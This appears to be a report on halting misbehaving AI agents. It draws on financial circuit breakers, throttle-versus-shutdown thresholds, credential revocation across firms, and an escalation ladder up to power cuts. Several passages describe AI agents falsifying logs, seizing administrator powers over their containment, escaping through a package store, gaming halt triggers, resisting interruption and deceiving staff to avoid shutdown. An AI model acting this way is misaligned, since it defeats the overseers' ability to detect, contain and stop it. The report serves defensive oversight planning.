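Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examine this kind of delay in a model of a typical AI developer built from public documents. One hazard they identify is a correct command to shut down an AI system that arrives after the damage is done, because the alert waited in a queue or the approval took too long. They note that a 30-minute monitoring delay could be a weakness when agents act quickly. In the example, the first 30,000 emails would go out during that delay. OpenAI's new limits,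 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to rule out a false alarm, would allow 60,000. Throttling the system after the first 30 minutes would reduce the total to 31,500 and still give staff the second 30 minutes to check.

Microsoft likewise puts containment before investigation. It aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, widen its measures over the next 24 hours and then fix the source, which may take longer. Some failures are too fast even for this, so the first measure has to be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

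A throttle can easily reduce harmful actions by less than it reduces requests. Suppose the vendor's program responds to the limit by putting five emails into each request. The provider has cut requests by 95%, but harmful emails fall by only 75%, and the three-hour total rises to 67,500. Staff should therefore count harmful actions after imposing a throttle, because requests will fall by 95% whether or not the program combines emails.

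### How likely must the incident be?

The same case can show how much evidence each step needs. Suppose a stop could still avoid harm of 1,000, in any unit of money. Throttling costs 1 and removes 95% of the harm, while shutdown costs 10 and removes all of it. The probability that the incident is real is *p*.

- Doing nothing has an expected cost of 1,000*p*.
- Throttling has an expected cost of 1 + 50*p*, because 5% of the harm gets through.
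- Shutdown costs 10 whether or not the incident is real.

Throttling has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when 950*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above about 0.1%. Shutdown has a lower expected loss than throttling when 50*p* is greater than 9, or *p* is above 18%. If the provider had no throttle, shutdown would already be worthwhile at 1%. A good throttle therefore makes it reasonable to act on much weaker evidence, and to wait for much stronger evidence before shutting everything down.

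With these costs, throttling is the better choice at a probability of either 4% or 7%. Staff therefore do not need to tell the two apart, which nobody can do in the middle of an incident. They can throttle the agents at 4%, read the logs, and then shut the agents down if the probability rises to 60% or lift the limit if the complaint turns out to be a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues give no numbers, but they also recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

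The thresholds move when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Throttling beats doing nothing above | Shutdown beats throttling above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18% |
| The throttle leaks and removes only 75% of the harm | 0.13% | 3.6% |
| The avoidable harm is 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Shutdown costs 100 | 0.1% | Never |
| Throttling costs 5 | 0.5% | 10% |

A leak hardly affects the decision to throttle but greatly strengthens the case for going further. If the throttle removes less than 10% of the harm, it is never the best choice, and the provider should go straight to shutdown once *p* exceeds 1%. A throttle is worth considering only if the share of the harm it removes exceeds the ratio of its cost to the cost of shutdown.

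Irreversible harm can count as larger harm, as in the third row, since nobody can recover any of it afterwards. But the choice also depends on how many actions it takes to cause the damage. Suppose one misdirected email in 100,000 reveals a woman's new address to a violent former partner. Between the half-hour mark and the end of the third hour, agents at full speed would have about a 78% chance of sending at least one such email, and throttled agents about a 7% chance. If the proportion is one in 1,000, at least one is almost certain to go out even with the throttle. In that case, a provider that cares mainly about preventing the first such email gains almost nothing from the throttle and should shut down at once.

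Even an immediate shutdown would probably come too late, because the agents would already have sent about 30 such emails in the first half hour. Only a check before each email is sent could prevent them. O'Brien and colleagues make this argument about instructions for designing a pathogen, where the damage may be done once the text reaches the user. They would authorise a filter to block such text without waiting for a person.

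Stops can do irreversible harm as well. If a hospital depends on the model, the harm from shutdown might be 100 instead of 10, and throttling then remains the better choice even when the incident is certain. The provider could shut down the vendor's agents and leave the hospital's service running, if it can tell the two apart. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company restricts everyone except customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services.

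### Repeated false alarms

A threshold of 0.1% implies about a thousand throttles for every real incident. This is acceptable in the calculation because each throttle counts as a loss of only 1. The public figures do not show how often providers interrupt people by mistake. OpenAI expects its cyber measures to affect a very small portion of traffic, while Vaughan points to dozens of developer reports of mistaken flags. Tech Jack Solutions cites an early Anthropic figure, not independently verified, of fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. It does not show how many of those sessions were dangerous. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught them all, 499 of every 500 rerouted sessions would be harmless at a fallback rate of 5%.

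The decision rule still justifies a measure that causes little disruption when only one alarm in 500 is real. But the rule treats each alarm separately, and operators who see many false alarms begin to dismiss alarms in general, which O'Brien and colleagues call alert fatigue. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could weaken a developer's controls over months. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, exceptions accumulate, and each change seems reasonable at the time. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from public documents and have not observed it inside a company.

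Suppose one monitor raises 500 alarms a year, of which one is real. Throttling on every alarm causes a total loss of 500 and prevents a loss of 950, for a net gain of 450. A second monitor raises two alarms a year, both real. If the first monitor's false alarms make staff miss a quarter of the second's alarms, the expected loss is about 475, which exceeds the gain. The provider would do better to improve the first monitor or switch it off.

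False alarms can make later throttles less effective as well as less welcome, because customers adapt. A vendor tired of needless throttles may program its agents to switch to another provider's model whenever a throttle begins. This keeps the service running, but the next throttle will not slow a faulty agent.

Fear of false alarms is only one reason companies act late. O'Brien and colleagues list lost revenue, damage to reputation, breach of contract and the risk that customers leave for a less cautious competitor. The company that stops a model suffers these losses immediately, while much of the avoided harm would have fallen on other people. The figure of 1,000 in the example includes harm to shoppers, and a provider that counted only its own losses would wait for much stronger evidence. Carlucci and colleagues also find that the published rules they studied specify who may expand an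 AI system's deployment but not who may reduce it by pausing, restricting or rerouting the system. Someone may hold that power internally, but if not, staff could agree that a throttle is justified and still have to wait for permission.

Microsoft regards unnecessary escalation as a minor problem and late escalation as a potentially severe one. This is persuasive for telling a manager about an odd alert, which interrupts no customer. When a measure does affect customers, the threshold for using it depends on how narrowly the provider can target it. Throttling only the one vendor does 1 unit of harm and is justified when the probability of a real incident is above 0.1%. If the provider cannot tell whose agents are sending the emails and has to throttle every customer, the harm might be 100 units, and the threshold rises to about 10.5%. A provider that can trace requests to particular customers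 can therefore act at a probability about a hundred times lower.

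## Automatic halts: what financial markets have learned

Someone has to decide to use each of the measures in the last section, and deciding takes time. A circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that halts activity automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. An official inquiry into the crash argued that markets stop working anyway when buyers run out, and that a planned halt is better than a chaotic one. The exchanges and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), have since revised the rules several times, usually after finding that they had set a limit at the wrong level.

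### From a falling index to a reopening auction

The market-wide rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC page for investors, gives the limits. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closes at 5,000 on Monday, Tuesday's limits are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The 15-minute halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards, because the market closes at 4 p.m. and a halt would disrupt the close.

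The exchanges and several trading firms describe the procedure in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

1. Before the market opens, a central data processor calculates the three limits from the last closing value.
2. From 9:30 a.m., the processor receives a new index value every second and compares it with the limits.
3. If the index has fallen 7%, the processor alerts all the exchanges. Each stock's primary listing exchange, its home market, then sends out a halt message for that stock.
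4. For 15 minutes no shares change hands, but traders can cancel orders and, on most exchanges, submit new ones.
5. The primary listing exchange reopens each stock with an auction. The other exchanges wait until it has done so.

An auction collects the waiting orders and sets the single price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose buyers want 900 shares at $24 but only 400 at $25, while sellers offer 800 shares at $24 and 1,000 at $25. At $24, 800 shares can trade, and at $25 only 400 can, so the auction price is $24. Without the auction, there might be few buyers for the first large sale after the halt, and it could push the price down again.

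The 15 minutes are a minimum. No rule sets a deadline for a stock to resume trading, and a stock with few orders can take longer.

### Price bands on single stocks

An index can hold steady while one stock collapses, so a separate system, called limit up-limit down (LULD), covers individual stocks. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that the system sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. Among shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. A large company's stock with an average of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

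If the lowest price that sellers will accept drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers accept those offers or sellers withdraw them in time. Otherwise, the primary listing exchange pauses the stock for five minutes and then reopens it by auction. The exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes, according to the LULD Plan. In 2025, the countdown began 97,195 times and led to 10,763 pauses. The 15-second wait therefore avoided a pause in almost nine in ten cases, most of which were presumably brief shortages of orders.

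A steady decline may not trigger a band, because the average moves with the price. A stock that loses 1% a minute, with trades evenly spread, stays about 2.5% to 3.5% below its five-minute average, so it never reaches a 5% band even though it has lost 18% after 20 minutes. The market-wide rule avoids this weakness because it measures every fall from the same closing value.

The exchanges plan a different arrangement for the night, when few people trade. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), bands of 20% should apply between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. from 6 December 2026. Trading in a stock will not pause automatically when its price reaches a band. The primary listing exchange may halt the stock if it sees good reason, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the night session so that the stock reopens when there are more buyers and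 sellers to set a price.

### Limits that were too low, then too high

The exchanges first set their limits at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow. In 1988 these were falls of 12% and 19%, but share prices rose, and by July 1996 they were only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but not by enough. On 27 October 1997, the Dow reached the lower limit at 2:36 p.m. after falling 4.54%. Trading stopped for half an hour, resumed, and stopped for the day at 3:30 p.m. with the Dow down 7.2%. SEC staff later counted 11 earlier days since 1945 on which the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54%, and found little sign that the market had been running out of buyers in October 1997.

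The exchanges then switched to percentage limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too loose on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. The Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then recovered within minutes. About 14% of securities lost more than a tenth of their value in the last few minutes of the fall, and some shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market-wide breaker did not trigger, and a 10% fall would not have triggered it either, because the 10% limit did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The only automatic halt came from the futures exchange CME, which paused its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds at about 2:45 p.m. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, but that alone cannot show that the pause was responsible.

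In 2012 the SEC approved the present limits of 7%, 13% and 20%. The data processor recalculates the corresponding levels every day. The SEC also approved the price bands that year, replacing a simpler single-stock breaker introduced after the flash crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

These rules would stop a firm whose software is placing orders by mistake only if the orders moved prices far enough. Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled orders for other brokers' customers. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened on 1 August 2012. Staff had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges. On the eighth, the new settings activated an old function that no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. The system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while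 trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, more than its first estimate of $440 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers malfunction too.

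The SEC's market access rule of 2010 was already meant to prevent this kind of accident. It requires a broker to check every order before it reaches an exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but no program used that limit to block orders. Knight relied on staff to watch a screen instead. The firm paid a $12 million penalty.

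### August 2015 and January 2016

The price bands also worked badly on 24 August 2015, when SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, roughly thirty times the daily average in 2025. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Many of the underlying shares opened late that morning, so traders could not work out what the baskets were worth, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. Pausing a fund did not help traders value it while the shares inside it were also paused or had not yet opened.

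Late openings also distorted the S&P 500, which then used only prices from each stock's primary listing exchange. The index's publisher later switched to prices from all exchanges. According to the published figures, the market never came close to a 7% fall that day, so the market-wide breaker did not trigger.

China's stock market circuit breaker took effect at the start of January 2016 and lasted four trading days. It halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. On 4 January the index reached the first limit, then reached the second soon after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both limits so quickly that the market was open for only about 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

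### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% limit first triggered a trading halt as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group lists the time of each halt to the second and how far the index had fallen from the previous close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
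| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halt procedures worked. Exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities each time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. As the index neared the limit on each of the four days, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses, and kept it open until every stock had resumed trading.

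The problems were in the connections between markets. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts had begun. CME did not receive the automatic message, so its staff heard about each halt on the conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later. By then, some 4,400 contracts had been traded.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The working group thinks they did, because prices became less volatile after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges agrees in its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, though both bodies represent the people who run the circuit breakers. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), which made the rules permanent. Three of the halts came so early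 in the day that there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with, and prices usually become less volatile during the morning anyway. Some stocks became more volatile after the halts. The SEC still approved the rules, partly because it accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

### Does a nearby limit speed up selling?

A trader who must sell today and sees a halt coming has a reason to sell now, before being shut out of the market. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in a 1994 paper. In his model, bringing orders forward in this way can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

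Evidence for the magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay studied price movements over five-minute intervals on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a stock could move no more than 7% in a day. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit by more than their recent movement would predict, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. Abad and Pascual studied the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction, and found no magnet effect.

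One explanation is that the effect depends on how much a trader loses by being caught in a halt. A trader loses little by waiting a few minutes for an auction. In China, the second limit was only two percentage points below the first and closed the market for the day, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. The American limits of 1997 were also close together, and the working group reports a belief that this added to the selling after the first halt. These explanations were made after the event, and nobody can test them by rerunning either day without the breaker.

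In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited China as a reason for raising the American limit from 7% to 10%. The working group rejected this after March 2020. It pointed out that the index fell past 7% on all four days and settled at levels unrelated to either 7% or 13%, and that on 11 March it fell 6.07% without reaching 7%. This is limited evidence against a magnet effect, which concerns the speed of selling before a halt. Where prices settle afterwards reveals little about that speed. On 16 March there was only one second of trading before the halt. 18 March was the only day when the index took a long time to reach the limit, and one day is little evidence. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which nobody has seen the market approach.

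### The attack on ION

A firm can also halt its dealings with a supplier by disconnecting from it. On 31 January 2023, criminals attacked ION Cleared Derivatives with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. ION's software processes trades in futures and options after they are made. The attack affected 42 clients, and firms cut their connections to ION to protect themselves. Some brokers had to process trades by hand, and the US derivatives regulator published its weekly report on traders' positions about three weeks late because it could not get reliable figures.

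The futures markets stayed open, and no auction could settle when clients should reconnect to ION. Each client had to decide for itself whether ION's systems were safe. It would want to know that ION had closed the attackers' way in, rebuilt the infected machines and replaced any stolen credentials, and it would have reason to trust an outside investigator's confirmation more than ION's own. It would also have to check its handwritten records against ION's before relying on either. If clients ask for different proof, a supplier may wait long after the repair for them to reconnect, so the industry has an interest in agreeing beforehand on what proof is enough.

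### Where an AI breaker could sit

Exchanges can halt trading because everyone accepts the same prices, all the trading venues follow the same rules, and an auction provides a known way to restart. An AI agent has no single number like a price that shows how it is doing. It acts through systems that belong to other firms, most of which have never agreed to stop on anyone's signal. The restart is even harder to copy. A timer is a sensible way to end a trading halt because new orders arrive during the halt and produce a better price, but waiting does not fix a faulty agent. An AI circuit breaker should therefore keep the agent stopped until somebody has found the cause.

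Knight's case is a more useful model than the market-wide breaker. The market access rule puts a fixed limit between a program and the outside world, outside the program's control. In the earlier kettle example, the retailer could put such a check between the agent program and the wholesalers' portals, and the payments firm could add another.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest putting circuit breakers on the systems that AI might damage, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. For example, a wholesaler's limit on unusual orders would work whichever firm's agent had gone wrong, even if that firm didn't know. They also propose that governments define dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help, and require a response when any model shows one. Testing for such abilities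 can inform the decision whether to release a model, but it will not detect an incident in progress after release.

### What to measure

The trigger for halting a running agent has to be something a machine can count within seconds. Each obvious candidate would have caught some of the incidents described so far and missed others.

| Measurement | Who could count it | What it would catch | What it would miss |
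|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | Deployer or tool supplier | A program stuck in a loop, like Knight's | Harmful actions at normal speed |
| Attempts to reach forbidden systems | Whoever runs the network | Agents leaving a test environment | Entry with stolen credentials that look valid |
| Money committed | Deployer or payments firm | The order for 6,000 kettles | Leaked data, deleted files |
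| Share of answers that users reject | Deployer | A faulty update | Harm to people who are not users |

A limit's unit matters as much as what it measures. The kettle agent mistakenly ordered 500 cases instead of 500 kettles, and a limit of 1,000 on the quantity in its order form would have let the order through. A limit on the order's price would have stopped it if the program read the price from the wholesaler. The agents that misdirected emails in the last section each sent one a minute. If that was their usual pace, a limit on speed would never have been triggered. Only comparing each recipient with the name on the order would have shown the fault.

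A limit on each agent can also miss activity spread across many agents. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions in July, and about 700 agents joined the attack. These figures come from different records, but together they suggest about 25 actions per agent, and no sensible limit on a single agent would have been that low. A limit on the total for all agents in the test might have worked, just as the market-wide breaker catches a fall spread over many stocks. The single-agent limit would still be necessary, since one runaway program may not stand out in a large total.

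Attempts at unauthorised access look like a more promising trigger, because in most businesses the normal number is close to zero. OpenAI's hacking test was an exception, since port sweeps were part of the exercise. A better trigger there would have counted only connections to addresses outside the test, and one confirmed connection could have been enough for a halt.

### Gaming the trigger

People who know a limit can stay just below it, for example by splitting a fraudulent payment into smaller ones. An agent under pressure to finish a task might find the same tricks without being taught. An agent that expects to be cut off might do the irreversible part of its task first, which would be a new kind of magnet effect. The studies of stock markets cannot show how likely this is. Exchanges publish their limits so that traders can plan around them. An AI firm could publish that a limit exists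 and what happens to customers when it is triggered, but keep the exact number secret.

A limit that adjusts to recent behaviour, like the price bands, can miss a gradual increase. If a breaker fires when an agent's activity doubles within an hour, an agent that raises its activity by 10% an hour will be doing almost ten times as much after a day without triggering it. A fixed limit prevents this but goes out of date, as the 250-point limit did. As agents become faster from one model to the next, a number chosen in January may be too low by summer. A firm could use both kinds and review the fixed one whenever it changes the model.

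The count can be false, since some of the July agents falsified their own records. The working group worried about measurement errors and asked for a second, independent calculation of the S&P 500, because every halt depends on that figure. The equivalent for an agent is to count at the tool or the network, where the agent cannot edit the result. Even this is not a guarantee, because in July agents gained administrator powers over the server meant to contain them. Barnett and colleagues warn that monitoring by software may be easier to subvert than other methods.

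Someone may also trigger the breaker on purpose. A competitor could flood a shop's agent with odd requests, or file hundreds of false complaints, to take it out of service on a busy day. The exchanges faced a similar problem when they chose what to measure. The working group preferred an index of 500 stocks to any single traded product because a brief shortage of buyers in one product could cause a false halt. An AI breaker could require two signals from different sources, such as unusually many refunds and a rise in complaints. If a single action can cause the harm, a halt that waits for a second signal would come too late, so the firm would have to accept some false halts. A short delay like the 15-second countdown has the same drawback. It suits a burst of price queries, but a bank transfer should wait until the countdown ends.

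### Rehearsals and near misses

A circuit breaker that has never been triggered may not work. The data processors test the market-wide system four times a year. Under rules the SEC approved in 2022, the brokers most important to the market must take part at least once a year and report whether they could receive the halt message, receive the message to resume, and send orders afterwards. An AI deployer could run the same exercise with its cloud host and tool suppliers to find out which of them still rely on a telephone call, as CME did in 2020.

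The exchanges must send the SEC a report on how any halt went within six months of it. They must also review the system after any market fall of more than 5%, even if trading did not halt. By that standard, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have required a review whether or not the staff on call had been right to let the test run.

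## Isolating a system whose parts belong to different firms

A circuit breaker helps only if someone installed it before the incident, and a model provider's limits and filters affect only the copies of the model that the provider serves. When neither stops an agent, responders have to cut it off through the firms that control its credentials, tools, servers, network links and electricity. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Some AI systems have also resisted being interrupted, so stopping a system should not depend on its cooperation.

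### The escalation ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the possible responses in six levels. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Model provider, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
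| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Model provider, cloud host | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Model provider | Copies already run on machines outside the provider's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
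| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre landlords | Many private firms have to act, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Responders might reach the top of the ladder for any of four reasons. The model provider may be unwilling to act, or it may be unable to. The AI system may be using the provider's credentials and monitoring against the provider. Or the people involved may fail to agree in time that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could bring about all four at once, for example by deceiving the staff who would order a shutdown.

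Two narrower measures fit between rungs 2 and 3. A tool supplier can refuse the agent's requests, and a cloud host can freeze the agent program's server. Freezing the server instead of deleting it keeps the program's memory for investigators. Responders should normally revoke the credentials first, because a program that restarts elsewhere with valid credentials can go on buying kettles.

### Why a revoked token keeps working

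Revoking a credential can take effect instantly within one company, but often does not between companies. Many services accept a token, a signed piece of data that records who holds it, what it permits and when it expires. Suppose the homeware chain's identity service, the program that manages its logins, issues such tokens to the kettle agent.

1. At 9:00, the identity service signs a token that lets the agent place orders until 10:00.
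2. The agent program sends the token with each order. The wholesaler's portal checks the signature and the expiry time itself, without contacting the retailer.
3. At 9:40, the retailer notices that the agent is ordering cases instead of single kettles and revokes its access. The identity service will issue no more tokens.
4. At 9:41, the program sends another order with the old token. The signature is genuine and the token has 19 minutes left, so the portal accepts the order.

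API Evangelist, a commentary site about software interfaces, gives the same example of a one-hour token whose holder loses authority after forty minutes. It points out that nothing in OAuth or OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for access and login, notifies the service accepting the token that the holder has lost authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines revocation as immediately invalidating an agent's active credentials. It also observes that agents often work across several trust domains, which it defines as environments where a single authority decides who gets access. The retailer's revocation takes effect immediately in its own domain, but the wholesaler's portal is in another domain and may still accept the agent's credentials.

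Shorter tokens reduce the delay. If the program renews its token each time it expires, and revocation is equally likely at any moment, a one-hour token stays usable for an average of 30 minutes after revocation. At one order a minute, that allows 30 more orders, while a five-minute token would allow two or three. But the program would have to renew a five-minute token 288 times a day instead of 24, and an outage of the identity service would stop every healthy agent within five minutes. The portal could instead check every order with the retailer as it arrives, which removes the delay but makes each order depend on the identity service being available.

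### Telling other firms about a revocation

The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for online identity, approved three specifications that let firms send one another security warnings after a user has signed in. According to the foundation, services that relied on another organisation's login previously had no way to receive security updates during a session, even though sessions often last days or weeks. The Shared Signals Framework carries the messages, RISC covers compromised accounts and credentials, and CAEP covers changes to sessions and access.

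*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the CAEP messages, which can refer to "human or robotic users". A "session revoked" message identifies the sender, the intended recipient and the session. It can also give the time of the revocation, the reason, and whether a person or an automatic policy was responsible. In the kettle case, the retailer's identity service would send this message at 9:40, and the portal would then refuse the token even though its signature was valid. In one of the specification's examples, which uses invented timestamps, the message goes out 168 seconds after the revocation. A delay that long would let through about three orders, compared with 20 if the portal waited for the token to expire.

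The message only notifies the wholesaler, which decides what to do. The two firms must have set up the connection beforehand. The specification lists the kinds of credential that a "credential change" message can describe, such as passwords, PINs and certificates. Firms can agree to add others, as they would need to for API keys, the fixed secret strings that many programs use. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products that exchange these messages, but a product can comply without supporting every use it describes. A retailer should send its wholesalers a test revocation to check that their portals act on it, because a certificate of compliance does not prove that they would.

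These messages could also help a firm find credentials it doesn't know its agent has, because a service can report each new session and credential, and the recipient can build a list of what is active. In July, however, OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts, so a message about a new session would have gone to the account's owner or the owner's employer, not to OpenAI. The exchange of 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found, was closer to what RISC is for. An automatic message could have reported those credentials as soon as OpenAI found them, but it could not have helped OpenAI find them sooner.

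### Agents that act for people and for other agents

If the kettle agent logs in as the purchasing manager, revoking its access also locks out the manager, just when the shops need someone to order by hand. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a token that records the person and the agent in separate fields. The wholesaler can then refuse the agent and still accept orders from the manager.

Revocation becomes harder when an agent passes some of its authority to another. Suppose the kettle agent asks a vendor's negotiating agent to agree a price, and the negotiating agent receives its own one-hour token at 9:39. If the retailer revokes the kettle agent's access at 9:40, the negotiating agent can carry on until 10:39 unless its token depends on the kettle agent's. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard, would require services to check the whole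 chain of delegation and never let an agent pass on more authority than it has. It also recommends time limits on delegated access and allows a maximum length for chains.

These checks require each firm to record the chain in a format the others can read. *AI Identity* reports that industry guidelines and a project at NIST, the US standards agency, both identify the lack of a standard format as blocking adoption by businesses.

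An agent may also have authority from more than one person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA that keeps a shared agent accessible as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. This lets colleagues keep using the agent when an employee leaves, but it could prevent a stop during an incident. If both the purchasing and the finance department have authorised the kettle agent, withdrawing one authorisation leaves it running. An emergency order should name the agent and cancel every authorisation it has.

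### A licensed model on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the upper rungs with a hypothetical case. A model provider licenses a closed (unpublished) model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm fine-tunes the model for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner provides space, power and network connections to many customers. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model provider no control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines that run it.

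Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, and nobody has a complete list of them. It starts extracting payments described as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders do. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

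The firm's monitoring fails, but the victims' monitoring may still work because the agent may not control their records. A hospital that sees an unexplained login can raise the alarm, but it has to persuade a firm whose own logs look normal. Independent evidence, such as the data centre's measurements of network traffic, would help.

Responders can revoke only the credentials they find. Suppose the agent has three credentials at each of 300 organisations, 900 in all, and responders find 95% of them. The agent still has 45. The cloud provider could suspend the firm's whole account, which would also disable credentials that nobody has listed, but not accounts that the agent created inside the hospitals' own systems.

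The model provider can cancel the licence, which gives it grounds to sue the firm but does not stop the program. If the contract had required a working remote stop, the provider would have had some leverage, but it could also have shut down a paying customer's operations. A firm that chose private deployment for its independence might not agree to that.

The deployer can still turn off its own machines once it believes the warning. If it refuses, the data centre operator can disconnect them without understanding the model or having its password. The operator may hesitate to cut off a paying customer on a stranger's word, and may need a court order to protect it from a claim for damages. Colgan and colleagues consider this the realistic route when private firms will not act voluntarily. The operator should disconnect only the machines the firm leases, if it can identify them, because other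 customers in the building may include the hospitals that the stop is meant to protect.

### Blocking every network route

Closing the agent's network connections stops it from reaching victims while keeping its machines available to investigators. The simplest way is for the data centre operator to unplug the machines' cables or block their ports. If the operator will not cooperate, the authorities have to approach the companies that carry the agent's traffic. If the building has links to five carriers and only four agree to block the agent, its traffic can move to the fifth, because networks are designed to route around a broken link.

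An agent can reach the internet through an internal service, so an effective block has to include every such service that will pass on its requests. In July, OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through a package store. A responder who blocked only the test machines' own outside connections would have left that route open.

A complete block might also prevent staff from sending a shutdown command or collecting logs remotely. Staff would then need either a separate management connection that the agent cannot use or someone in the building. The block also does not stop programs that the agent has already placed elsewhere. In Colgan and colleagues' case, programs left in a hospital's network could keep running after the data centre went offline.

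### Power cuts and backup generators

Cutting off a data centre's grid power may not stop the AI system running there, because data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection.

An incident on 22 July 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. According to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. The utility, Dominion Energy, said it had not disconnected any data centres and that their own control systems had moved them to backup power. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the lost demand at 3.8 gigawatts, while some other reports give about 3. The regional grid operator, PJM, called it the largest such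 event in its history. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, compares it to a 2024 case investigated by NERC, the North American grid reliability body. PJM is now considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. These would make sudden switches to backup power less frequent, but backup generators would still start if the utility deliberately cut the supply.

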